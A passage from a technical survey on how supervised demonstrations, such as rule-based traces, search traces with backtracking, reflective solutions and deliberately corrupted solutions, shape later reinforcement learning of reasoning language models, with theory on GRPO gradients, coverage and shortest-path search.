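| B | 40% on all | 40% | 98% | 0.49 |

Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick A, which cannot improve. The less extreme version can improve, but about 85% of its groups are wasted. Pass@8 would have ranked the models correctly, with 50% for A and 98% for B.

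The last column uses the true success rate, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) does when deriving the factor. In real groups, $\alpha$ varies by chance, which lowers the average factor. For B the drop is small, from 0.49 to 0.45. For a problem with a success rate of 1%, the true rate gives a factor of 0.10, but groups of eight average only 0.026 because most contain no success.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps GRPO learn from problems that the model rarely solves. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains that the strength of the signal is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division, but would be proportional to $p(1-p)$ without it. At a success rate of 10%, the signal is 60% of its maximum with the division and 36% without it. However, the signal from rare successes is noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one attempt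 in the group is correct, $\bar g_+$ comes from that attempt alone. The update then reinforces the attempt's accidental features along with whatever made it correct.

### Measuring influence in the iGSM models

Computing $\mathcal{K}$ exactly would require comparing gradients with as many entries as the model has parameters, so Cen and colleagues approximated it. They computed gradients only for LoRA weights (a small set of extra weights attached to the model) and randomly projected each gradient to 8,192 dimensions, which roughly preserves inner products. They then combined the projected gradients with the advantages from their eight attempts per problem to estimate the influence of each group.

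They plotted these estimates separately for each level of rollout accuracy, so differences in $\alpha$ cannot explain the gaps between models. The BRIDGE checkpoints, trained on traces with added behaviours, had clearly larger influence than those trained on plain traces. Shuffling the problem sentences or reordering the steps gave about the same influence as plain traces. This matches the RL results, in which BRIDGE improved by far the most.

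The match is encouraging but not a strict test of the formula. The researchers calculated influence with the formula, so the only independent check is whether checkpoints with higher estimated influence gained more from RL. They compared a handful of data sets on two base models and measured influence only before RL began. A stricter test would predict the improvement from each update and compare it with the actual improvement.

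Two other results suggest that $\mathcal{K}$ matters more than $\alpha$. Keeping only problems with mixed results, which had not helped the plain checkpoint, also made little difference to RL from the BRIDGE checkpoint and slightly hurt Qwen-1.5B. Cen and colleagues suggest that filtering controls accuracy only at the start and does not improve $\mathcal{K}$. On PromptBench, the BRIDGE checkpoint of Qwen-1.5B gained more than twice as much as the plain one from a much lower starting accuracy (2.2% versus 13.6%). If those accuracies applied to every problem, the factors would be about 0.15 and 0.34, and the plain checkpoint should have learned faster. The easier problems in the RL set probably brought the real factors closer together.

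Proposition 3.1 restates the puzzle about rule-based traces in terms of a measurable quantity, $\mathcal{K}$, but does not solve it. The formula does not explain why plain traces lead to a low $\mathcal{K}$, because $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the whole network and nobody has derived it from the text of the demonstrations.

### Vanishing gradients

The point about uniform rewards is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for any bounded reward. Let $V(x)$ be the model's expected reward on input $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward across its outputs. Then

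$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the output length and $\gamma(x)$ measures how sensitive the model's raw token scores are to its parameters. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear, so a model that is uniformly mediocre on an input learns as little from it as one that is uniformly excellent. The bound works in one direction only, because a large $\sigma$ does not guarantee a large gradient.

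Razin and colleagues also proved a similar bound for PPO, which GRPO developed from. Neither bound applies directly to GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which strengthens weak signals but only in groups with mixed results.

Razin and colleagues showed that RL can learn slowly even when it doesn't depend on sampling a good output. They used classification tasks with few possible labels, so they could compute the exact gradient by checking every label. They first trained a classifier to spread its probability over several labels for each example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, RL could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT did so quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that RL needs time of order at least $1/\sigma^2$ and SFT at most $\log(1/\sigma)$. With $\sigma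 = 0.01$, these are 10,000 and about 5, ignoring constants.

A short round of SFT was the remedy that worked. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering data set, RL alone reached a test reward of 0.12, and SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus did not improve the training reward. More randomness does not help much if nearly all the extra outputs are equally bad. When SFT used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, RL still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT.

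These experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small by current standards, on tasks that did not involve long reasoning. They show why RL benefits from some SFT but did not compare different kinds of demonstration. Vanishing gradients are unlikely to be the main problem for plain iGSM traces, since training only on problems with mixed results did not help. They are a more plausible cause on Knights and Knaves, where students trained on rule-based traces may have solved very few puzzles when RL began.

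### Why low imitation loss can hide poor coverage

SFT usually makes the demonstrations more probable on average, while RL may depend on rare solutions. Chen and colleagues explain the difference using the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ from their definition of coverage. The average of its logarithm over reference responses is the KL divergence, which equals the model's loss minus the lowest possible loss. Coverage instead depends on how often the ratio is very large, and a few ratios can be enormous even when the average is low.

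For example, suppose the reference gives one solution 90% of the time and another 10%. The first student gives them probabilities of 99.999% and 0.001%. The second gives them 18% and 2%, and puts the other 80% on text that the reference never produces. The KL divergence is 0.83 for the first student and 1.61 for the second, so the first has the lower loss. But the first student is 10,000 times less likely than the reference to produce the rare solution. If a problem requires that solution, the first student will need about 100,000 attempts to produce it and the second about 50.

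The loss also grows with length. An excess of 0.01 per token adds up to a KL divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens. The simplest bound that Chen and colleagues derive from KL divergence is then uninformative about coverage until $N$ exceeds about 60,000. In practice, coverage can be much better than this bound suggests. Their main theorem bounds the share of reference responses that the model misses, and that bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and does not depend explicitly on their length.

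Coverage can be good even when the loss is terrible. If some behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 reference responses, a set of 1,000 demonstrations will probably not contain it. A simple model that copies the observed frequencies will then give it zero probability, which makes the expected loss infinite even though the model misses only 0.01% of the reference's responses.

The theorem assumes that the model family can represent the reference distribution exactly, that training finds the best fit in that family, and that the problems come from the same distribution before and after SFT. Coverage can be worse under ordinary gradient descent. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which it worsens with length, and prove that normalising the gradients removes this dependence.

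They also propose a way to choose between checkpoints. They compare each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out demonstrations to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability. They then choose the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. On their graph task, this method picked checkpoints with a higher pass@N than choosing by KL divergence did.

#### Coverage of a rule-based trace

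Suppose a program makes no random choices and so prints one trace per problem. The reference then gives that trace a probability of 1, and the ratio is one divided by the student's probability. Coverage at $N$ becomes the share of problems on which the student gives the correct trace a probability of $1/N$ or less. On every other problem, $N$ attempts have at least a 63% chance of including that trace. So a student that covers rule-based traces well, in this formal sense, can already produce correct answers by repeated sampling.

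This is in tension with Yao and colleagues' explanation that rule-based traces fail because they cover too few ways of reasoning. Both could hold if the RL problems are harder than the demonstrations, which breaks the assumption of a single problem distribution. That applies to Knights and Knaves and iGSM-hard, but not to iGSM-medium. Both could also hold if too few distinct problems leave the student with poor coverage even of the program's own traces on new problems, or if RL needs more than an occasional success.

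Checking whether coverage of the traces is poor would take little compute. *TailSFT* (2026) notes that the reference probabilities are usually unknown and uses pass@k with a large $k$ as a substitute. When a deterministic program generates the traces, these probabilities are known, so one could add up the student's log-probabilities on held-out traces. The result would still depend on exact wording, since a correct solution in different words would not be counted. Chen and colleagues name a more semantic measure of coverage as future work.

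Even good coverage does not guarantee that RL will succeed. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a problem in which the model makes only one choice, starts with good coverage and receives exact gradients, yet policy-gradient training fails. Earlier theory showed that this training can stay close to a bad choice for a long time if the best choice starts out unlikely.

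### When a few good demonstrations are enough

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which RL works extremely well. The task is to multiply $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, which amounts to finding whether the number of −1s is even or odd. A fraction $p$ of the demonstrations are long, giving the running product after each number, and the rest are short, giving only the answer.

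Each step of a long demonstration is easy to learn because it needs only the previous product and the next number. Predicting the answer without these steps is very hard for a neural network to learn when $d$ is large. After training on the mixture, the model therefore writes a long, correct response with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, so it is right $(1+p)/2$ of the time, or 62.5% when $p = 0.25$.

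Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, does much worse. All long responses and half of the short ones begin with the first number, $x_1$. After that token, the model continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. Stopping is more likely when $p < 1/3$, so the model outputs $x_1$ as its answer and does no better than chance. Transformers trained from scratch changed behaviour at about the same threshold.

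RL increases the share of long responses because they are always right, while short ones are right only half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse STaR, which trains the model on its own correct responses. Each round doubles the odds of a long response, changing the share from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. A share of 25% rises to 40% in one round, which passes the threshold, while a share of 1% takes six rounds to pass it.

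The proof covers a series of linear predictors, with a reward that checks every step. It guarantees success in a number of training steps that is polynomial in $d$, provided that long demonstrations are not exponentially rare. In experiments with transformers and $d = 50$, GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone also raised accuracy from chance to 100%. RL sometimes failed if it began before the model had learned the long form properly. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when only 5% of the solutions kept their reasoning. After SFT, accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with all the reasoning, and RL quickly closed the gap.

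The long demonstrations in the parity task show that rule-based traces, with a fixed procedure, a fixed format and no mistakes, can be good preparation for RL. But RL succeeds here because the demonstrations include both a method that works and one that does not. If every demonstration were long, the student would solve the task after SFT and RL would have nothing to add. The task also needs no search, because each step follows from the last, so the student never has to choose a direction or abandon one.

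### Shortest paths and the ability to turn back

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies a task in which wrong turns are unavoidable. It represents reasoning as a walk through a graph. A path leads from the start to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. Each branch also has $K$ places where $L$ parallel edges join the same two points. The model chooses each move based only on the edge it has just crossed and the direction in which it crossed it. It does not see the target, so it cannot know which branch to take and can only learn how to search.

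Before further training, the model picks at random among the available edges. Wei and Kim then train it in two ways.

- **SFT** uses only shortest paths from the start to a leaf. The model learns to keep going forward whenever it faces forward. No demonstration contains a backward move, so the probabilities of what to do while facing backward never change.
- **RL** rewards the model for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for each move. The model learns to keep going forward when it faces forward and to keep going back when it faces back.

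The RL model finds a target in an expected number of moves proportional to $WK$. For the SFT model, the expected number is proportional to $WL^K$, which grows exponentially with the depth of the branch. In Wei and Kim's simulation with 15 branches ($W$), 15 sets of parallel edges per branch ($K$) and 5 edges per set ($L$), the RL model needed about 900 moves. With these values, the $L^K$ factor for the SFT model is $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion.

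The cause is easier to see in a smaller graph, with $K = 3$ and $L = 5$. The values below are the expected number of moves from the leaf of a wrong branch back to the fork. The SFT value comes from the recurrence in Wei and Kim's proof.

| Model | Moves from leaf to fork |
|---|---|
| Before SFT or RL | 87 |
| After SFT on shortest paths | 1,580 |
| After RL | 7 |

SFT has made the model worse at leaving a dead end, although it did not change any backward probability. On the way back, the model reaches points where one edge leads towards the fork and five lead forward again, and it usually takes one of the five. The original model then wanders and soon gets another chance to turn round, but the SFT model continues forward to the dead end and has to start back again.

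RL can fix this because the model visits dead ends during its own attempts, and attempts that leave them quickly receive a smaller penalty. A model facing backward in the middle of a branch may be returning from a leaf or may have turned round by accident, so early in training the gradient there can favour going forward. Once the model moves forward reliably, accidental turns become rare and the gradient favours going back.

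Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the RL model's own attempts, including detours, makes a fresh model efficient too. The problem is therefore the shortest-path demonstrations, not imitation itself. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports a consistent result from an experiment in which language models explored a hidden graph. Training on successful paths alone mostly taught the models the format of those paths, while training with failed branches gave them a signal for when to turn back.

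#### Reinforcement learning after shortest-path training

Wei and Kim start RL from the original model, while developers normally start it from the SFT checkpoint. Taken at face value, the theorem gives no reason to expect RL to fail from that checkpoint. SFT leaves some probability on every backward move, so RL can still reinforce those moves. SFT also makes forward movement reliable, which should remove the early confusion in the middle of the branch. In this idealised setting, RL would probably repair the SFT model as well.

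However, the proof lets every attempt run until it reaches the target. It seems doubtful that a limit on length would give the same results as a penalty when RL starts from the SFT model, though Wei and Kim expect it to. On a graph with three branches like the one above, most attempts that enter a wrong branch would hit a limit of 100 moves before getting back to the fork. About a third of attempts would enter the right branch by luck and succeed. GRPO groups would therefore contain both successes and failures, with a healthy factor of about 0.47, but nearly all the correct attempts would contain no backtracking. Reinforcing them would only strengthen forward movement, which is already certain. Actual RL runs do limit length. Cen and colleagues, for example, allowed 2,560 tokens per attempt on iGSM.

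The proof also assumes that training uses only the sign of each gradient, so every parameter moves at the same speed however weak its signal is. This assumption rules out the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe. Adam, the usual optimiser, behaves somewhat like this, but its gradients come from a limited number of attempts, and the resulting noise can easily hide a weak signal.

The theory may understate the damage in another respect. Wei and Kim's model has a separate parameter for each possible move, so learning to go forward cannot change what it does when facing backward. A language model uses the same parameters for both, so training it on thousands of traces that never turn back could also lower the probability of turning back. RL would then have less to reinforce than the theorem assumes.

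The theorem fits iGSM traces better than Knights and Knaves traces. The iGSM traces go straight to the answer, much like a shortest path, and adding occasional detours was one of the changes that helped RL on iGSM. Knights and Knaves traces do contain dead ends, but their rejections are only one sentence long. This may teach a student to report a contradiction but not to backtrack after several steps of mistaken reasoning.

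## Experiments that add backtracking and checking to demonstrations

Wei and Kim prove that a model trained only on shortest paths becomes worse at leaving dead ends. Several groups have tested a similar idea on language models by adding failed attempts and checks to demonstrations before running RL. Many used the number game Countdown because a search program can generate as many failed attempts as they need.

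### Searches written by a program

In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number once. With four numbers, the first move has 24 options (six pairs and four operations), the second has 12 and the last has 4, which makes 1,152 sequences. Checking an answer takes one comparison, but the player can't tell from the problem which first move is right.

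*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. A depth-first search follows one sequence of operations to its end before trying another. It starts with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is still unused, and combining it with 10 gives 13 or 7. The search goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which combines with the remaining 5 to give 11 or 1. It then goes back again and finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A solution-only demonstration contains just those last two operations, while a search trace contains every step, including lines such as "13,10 unequal: No Solution".

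In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 search traces. The traces came from 12 search procedures, and only 57% reached the target. They trained another model of the same size on 500,000 correct demonstrations that showed only the solution. The search model solved 51.27% of new problems, and the solution-only model solved 25.73%.

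The search model then improved through training on its own attempts. STaR added about 5 percentage points, and an RL method called APA added about 6. Although the models had first been trained on traces from a rule-based program, the improved versions solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which that program's search had failed, and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 procedures could solve.

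The comparison with solution-only training is less clear, because the search model can try dozens of combinations in one response while the solution-only model makes a single attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by giving both models the same amount of computation. The solution-only model could use this to make many separate attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, the solution-only model did better on Countdown, while the search model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

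#### When a fixed search order limits the student

In the Countdown experiment, Qin and colleagues used a single depth-first search program, which solved 57% of the games. The student learned the program's bad decisions along with its good ones, and tended to visit many dead ends on the same problems where the program had. Increasing the student's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, although it did help the model trained only on solutions. The student was already close to the limit set by its demonstrations. In Sudoku, the program solved 98% of the puzzles, so the student had much more room to improve. Sudoku's search tree is also deeper, which makes backtracking more valuable.

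Two changes to the Countdown traces raised the limit. Mixing 32 search strategies helped somewhat. Leaving out one step of the search, so that the student had to work it out internally, made the search model perform about as well as the solution-only model.

GRPO then removed much of the limit. With up to 4,096 tokens per response, the search model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, even though RL used only problems it had already seen in SFT. Its choices also became less like the program's. The solution-only model's accuracy on a single attempt rose to just over 40%, but giving it more attempts no longer helped much because its attempts had become too similar. GRPO mainly made it reliable on problems it could already solve at least once in 64 attempts.

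This is the clearest evidence against rejecting all rule-based traces. One program wrote every trace with the same templates and search order, and more than 40% of the traces never reached an answer, yet RL produced a large gain. At least two differences from the traces of Yao and colleagues could explain this result. Each trace includes every failed branch, so even a single trace contains many alternatives. The traces also cover 500,000 different games, whereas Yao and colleagues built each set from at most 1,000 seed problems. Qin and colleagues' main Countdown models had only 17 million parameters and no pretraining, so a pretrained model might respond differently.

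Full searches also quickly become impractical. With five input numbers, one trace can run to 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that *Stream of Search* guided its searches with rules of thumb to keep traces short, which made the searches less successful.

### How many dead ends to include

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, directly varied the number of dead ends in demonstrations for a pretrained student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For Countdown and Sudoku, their program first found a solution, then added a chosen number of wrong branches as detours. In a third task, Arc 1D, the solver works out a rule from pairs of one-dimensional grids and applies it to a new grid, so a detour meant trying a wrong rule first. The table gives accuracy before any training and after both SFT and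 RL.

| Task | Original model | Best number of backtracks | Final accuracy with that number | Final accuracy with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks. This is plausible because a larger search space contains more wrong turns, but three tasks are not much evidence for a trend. The original model scores about the same on all three, so the ranking by difficulty depends largely on the size of the search space. The Sudoku results are also erratic, since RL broke down after demonstrations with one or ten backtracks but worked after those with none or five. Unstable training may explain this pattern as much as the number of backtracks does.

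On Arc 1D, the best demonstrations were rule-based traces that went straight to the answer. They led to a final score of 90.8%, though this does not show how much of the improvement came from RL. The result still suggests that detours help only when the task requires search, and that they mostly teach the student to make unnecessary mistakes when it can find the rule directly.

#### Wrong answers and mismatched problems

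Cai and colleagues also tested whether the demonstrations had to be correct. On eight tasks, they trained the model with RL alone, collected its short solutions and sorted them into correct and incorrect. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on one group or the other and ran RL again. Starting from correct solutions beat RL alone on every task except Countdown and Sudoku. Compared with RL alone, starting from incorrect solutions changed the result in the same direction as starting from correct ones on seven of the eight tasks.

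They repeated the test on Countdown with long solutions from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. After RL, models performed about the same whether their demonstrations had ended in a correct answer, a wrong answer or no readable answer.

But when the researchers paired each problem with a trace written for a different one, final accuracy was 0.0% on Arc 1D, Countdown and Sudoku. The shuffled traces contained as much backtracking as the originals, but the student learned from them to ignore the question, and RL could not undo this. A relevant attempt that ends in a wrong answer is apparently much less harmful than reasoning about the wrong problem. Experiments that corrupt the arithmetic inside a trace test intermediate cases.

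### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Some models already backtrack before they see any demonstrations. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL setup, using PPO for 250 steps with four attempts per problem. Both started with low accuracy on Countdown, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate from around step 30.

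The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four behaviours in the responses.

- **Verification** is checking a result, for example by comparing it with the target.
- **Backtracking** is giving up an approach after finding that it does not work.
- **Subgoal setting** is choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the target. To reach 75, for example, the model might look for a number that divides it.

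Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size and still did little backtracking. As Qwen improved during RL, it verified and backtracked more. Gandhi and colleagues argue that RL can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the behaviours caused the improvement. The researchers therefore primed the models with a short round of SFT before RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations and was told which behaviours to use and which to avoid. Each set of behaviours had 1,000 training examples, and the models made five passes over them.

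| Demonstrations before RL | Llama's result after RL |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Empty chain of thought | about 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the four-behaviour demonstrations | about 30–35% |
| Backtracking alone | large improvement |
| Backtracking with verification, subgoals or backward chaining (three separate sets) | large improvement |
| All four behaviours | similar to Qwen's 60% or better |
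| All four behaviours, wrong solutions only | same as with correct solutions |

After a model was trained on demonstrations of all four behaviours, RL increased verification and backtracking and reduced the other two. Training on the empty demonstrations also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had previously explored with. A small amount of SFT can therefore suppress useful habits from pretraining, which may also be a risk with terse rule-based traces.

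The placeholder control rules out length alone as the explanation, but it does not isolate the behaviours because placeholder text contains no reasoning. A better control would be solutions by Claude of the same length that never check a result or backtrack. All five behaviour sets included backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether verification would be enough by itself.

The wrong solutions probably failed in a fairly harmless way. A Countdown attempt can contain valid arithmetic and sensible rejections and still fail because it never finds the right combination. Much like the result of Cai and colleagues, this result therefore supports the narrow claim that the final answer need not be correct.

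A further experiment came closer to isolating the behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the four behaviours, then used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, giving two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. Llama matched Qwen's improvement in RL after training on the set rich in these behaviours, but improved little after training on the other. Style and quantity are unlikely to explain the difference, because the same model rewrote both sets in the same format and they were the same size. The original pages may still have differed in topic or difficulty.

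### Long chains of thought in mathematics

Countdown makes the effect of backtracking easy to see, but it is a narrow task. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared long and short demonstrations on MATH, a collection of competition-style math problems. The long demonstrations came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. From both models, they kept only solutions with correct answers.

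With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, SFT on long demonstrations reached over 70% on the MATH-500 test and was still improving, while SFT on short ones levelled off below 55%. RL then added more than 3 points to models trained on long demonstrations and almost nothing to those trained on short ones. The two sets of demonstrations differed in length, teacher and amount of backtracking, so the effects of these three factors can't be separated, though correctness cannot explain the difference in results. The RL reward also penalised long wrong answers less than short ones, which may have favoured models that already wrote long chains.

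Yeo and colleagues next tested whether they could assemble equally good long demonstrations by prompting. They prompted a model that normally writes short solutions to work through prescribed actions in sequence, such as clarifying the question, breaking it down and solving a step. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the reflections, including corrections. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200,000 of these assembled demonstrations and another on a similar number from QwQ-32B-Preview. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RL.

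| Demonstrations | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by prompting | 48.2 → 52.4 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 18.1 → 19.2 |
| From QwQ-32B-Preview | 54.1 → 59.4 | 3.5 → 4.0 | 21.8 → 25.2 | 32.0 → 34.6 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that RL can significantly improve the model trained on QwQ's solutions but not the one trained on assembled solutions. That conclusion is too strong for MATH-500, the test closest to the training problems, where the two models gained 5.3 and 4.2 points, respectively. The contrast is clearer on TheoremQA, which covers science and mathematics more broadly.

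Adding the right kinds of steps is therefore not always enough. The template behaviours that Cen and colleagues added to iGSM traces did work, but the program could place each reflection where it was needed. A prescribed sequence of actions may put a reflection where there is nothing to correct, which could explain the weaker result, although the two sets also had different authors.

### The word "wait" and checks that matter

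A check can improve an answer only if its result can change what the model does next. When a model compares 13 with 10 in a Countdown trace, it stops searching if the numbers are equal and backtracks if they are not. But a model can also write "Wait, let me double-check", repeat its calculation and carry on as before.

Counting reflection phrases does not distinguish reasoning toward an answer from checking or summarising one already reached. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's output for 17 terms such as "reconsider" and "check again", and "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections it found. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of "wait" into those before and those after a jump in the probability of the model's answer. Before the jump, the word usually introduces further reasoning or another option. After it, the model has generally reached its solution and is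 double-checking or summarising it.

Models also check their work without using such words. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen stopped writing comments like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" late in RL and tried one combination after another until one worked. In a case study in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), a model that could not write words like "wait" still verified its solution, though more briefly. Yeo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 77.4% with RL alone, without significantly increasing its use of "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively".

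Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models and used a language model to mark every point where a possible answer appeared. More than 90% of the reflections between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. This method covers only reflection after a complete answer, so it misses the dead ends that a model abandons before reaching one. Those earlier dead ends are closer to the kind in Wei and Kim's theorem.

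The same researchers made training sets by cutting demonstrations off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping each set at 28 million tokens. Students trained on demonstrations with six answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on demonstrations with one, but nearly all of the improvement was in their first answers. Reflective demonstrations may therefore help by showing several routes to a solution, even if the student never learns to correct itself. The comparison used only SFT, so it doesn't show whether RL would make more use of the reflections.

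#### Reflection phrases in models that read images

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) gives the strongest evidence against selecting demonstrations by their reflection phrases. It studies models that solve math problems containing images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already used phrases such as "re-check" before RL. MM-EUREKA, a version of that model trained with GRPO, used them about twice as often, but responses containing them were correct less often (18.7% compared with 20.2%).

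These two figures prove little, since a model may write "re-check" mainly on problems it finds hard. The training experiment is more informative. It compared 10,000 correct solutions with reflection phrases from a 32-billion-parameter teacher with 10,000 randomly chosen solutions from the same teacher's training set. After SFT and GRPO, the student trained on the random solutions did better. Choosing solutions by phrase did not prepare the student better for reinforcement learning, though it may also have favored certain problems or lengths.

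Another set of demonstrations joined a wrong solution to a right one with a fixed sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps we could consider it from a different perspective". The sentence gives no reason for doubting the first solution, so the student learns to start over after a wrong attempt but not to find the error. The table compares this set with others by the average score of a 3-billion-parameter student on four benchmarks.

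| Demonstrations | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.79 |
| Correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter teacher | 47.45 | 50.01 |
| Wrong solution, fixed sentence, right solution | 47.39 | 48.72 |
| Draft, the model's own critique, revised answer | 45.87 | 49.54 |
| Correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher | 49.46 | 50.84 |
| Wrong solutions only | 45.22 | 48.26 |

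After SFT, the fixed-sentence set scored nearly the same as the ordinary set from the 7-billion-parameter teacher, but it gained half as much from RL and finished no better than RL without demonstrations. The set with written critiques started lower and gained more. This may be because a critique, unlike a fixed sentence, refers to the draft it follows, but the differences are only a point or two.

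Correctness mattered more here than on Countdown. Students trained only on wrong solutions finished 2.6 points below those trained on correct ones, and slightly below models trained with RL alone. A wrong solution to an image problem may be based on a misreading of the image, which is worse to imitate than a failed Countdown search whose arithmetic is valid.

### Separating behaviour from length and teacher style

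In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) extended these tests to newer students, training Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct to answer questions by searching for information. Before RL, they trained the students on Gemini 2.5 Flash demonstrations selected for four behaviours suited to the task: verifying information, judging the authority of sources, adapting the search and recovering from errors. After RL, these students did better than those trained on random or correct-only demonstrations from the same teacher. Demonstrations with the behaviours worked about as well with wrong final answers as with correct ones.

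The demonstrations came from the same teacher, so style is unlikely to explain the difference. The web-search sets were also similar in size, at about 20,000 steps each. But demonstrations with all four behaviours were longer, averaging 6.8 steps, compared with 4.6 for the random ones and 3.9 for the correct-only ones. The students also took more steps after SFT, so they may have benefited partly from learning to search for longer.

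*Learning When to Look* (2025) reports that SFT on text and then on images makes verification, backtracking and subgoal setting much more frequent. It attributes the success of later RL to this increase, but the increase alone does not show that these behaviours caused the gain. The list of four behaviours is probably not ideal, since the larger set that Yao and colleagues used generally worked better.

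The main comparisons followed by RL control for different things.

| Comparison | Same author for both sets | Same length per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues: four behaviours or placeholder text | no | yes |
| Gandhi and colleagues: web pages with or without the behaviours | yes, after rewriting | only the total was equal |
| Qin and colleagues: full search or solution only | yes, a program | no |
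| Cai and colleagues: different numbers of backtracks | yes, a program | no |
| Yeo and colleagues: long or short solutions | no | no |
| Jin and colleagues: selected or random demonstrations | yes | no |

None of these comparisons changes only the behaviour while keeping the author and length of each demonstration fixed. A program could easily generate demonstrations for such a comparison in Countdown. One set would contain dead ends that are detected and abandoned. The other would have the same number of words, but its checks would always confirm a correct step. If both sets prepared a model equally well for RL, length or the habit of checking would be enough. If only the first set worked, the model would need examples in which a check changes the next step.

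## Experiments that make demonstrations wrong on purpose

Yao and colleagues showed that accuracy is not enough for demonstrations to prepare a model well for RL. It may not be necessary either, since in several experiments on backtracking, demonstrations with useful behaviours worked about as well with wrong final answers as with right ones. But a wrong answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), two language models graded 10,000 wrong attempts from each dataset and marked most of the intermediate reasoning correct. A stricter test therefore has to put errors into the reasoning itself.

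### One mistake in every solution

Misra, Vinod and Dai did this on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. To make the errors realistic, they ran RL on a lightly trained copy of the model, collected 601 of its wrong solutions and sorted them by hand. Six types of error covered 93.51% of these solutions.

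A program then put one error of a chosen type into a correct solution and carried the wrong number through the later steps. The table shows this for a problem that asks for the size of a class in which two-thirds of the students have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and six students have both.

| Error | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3/2 = 18 |
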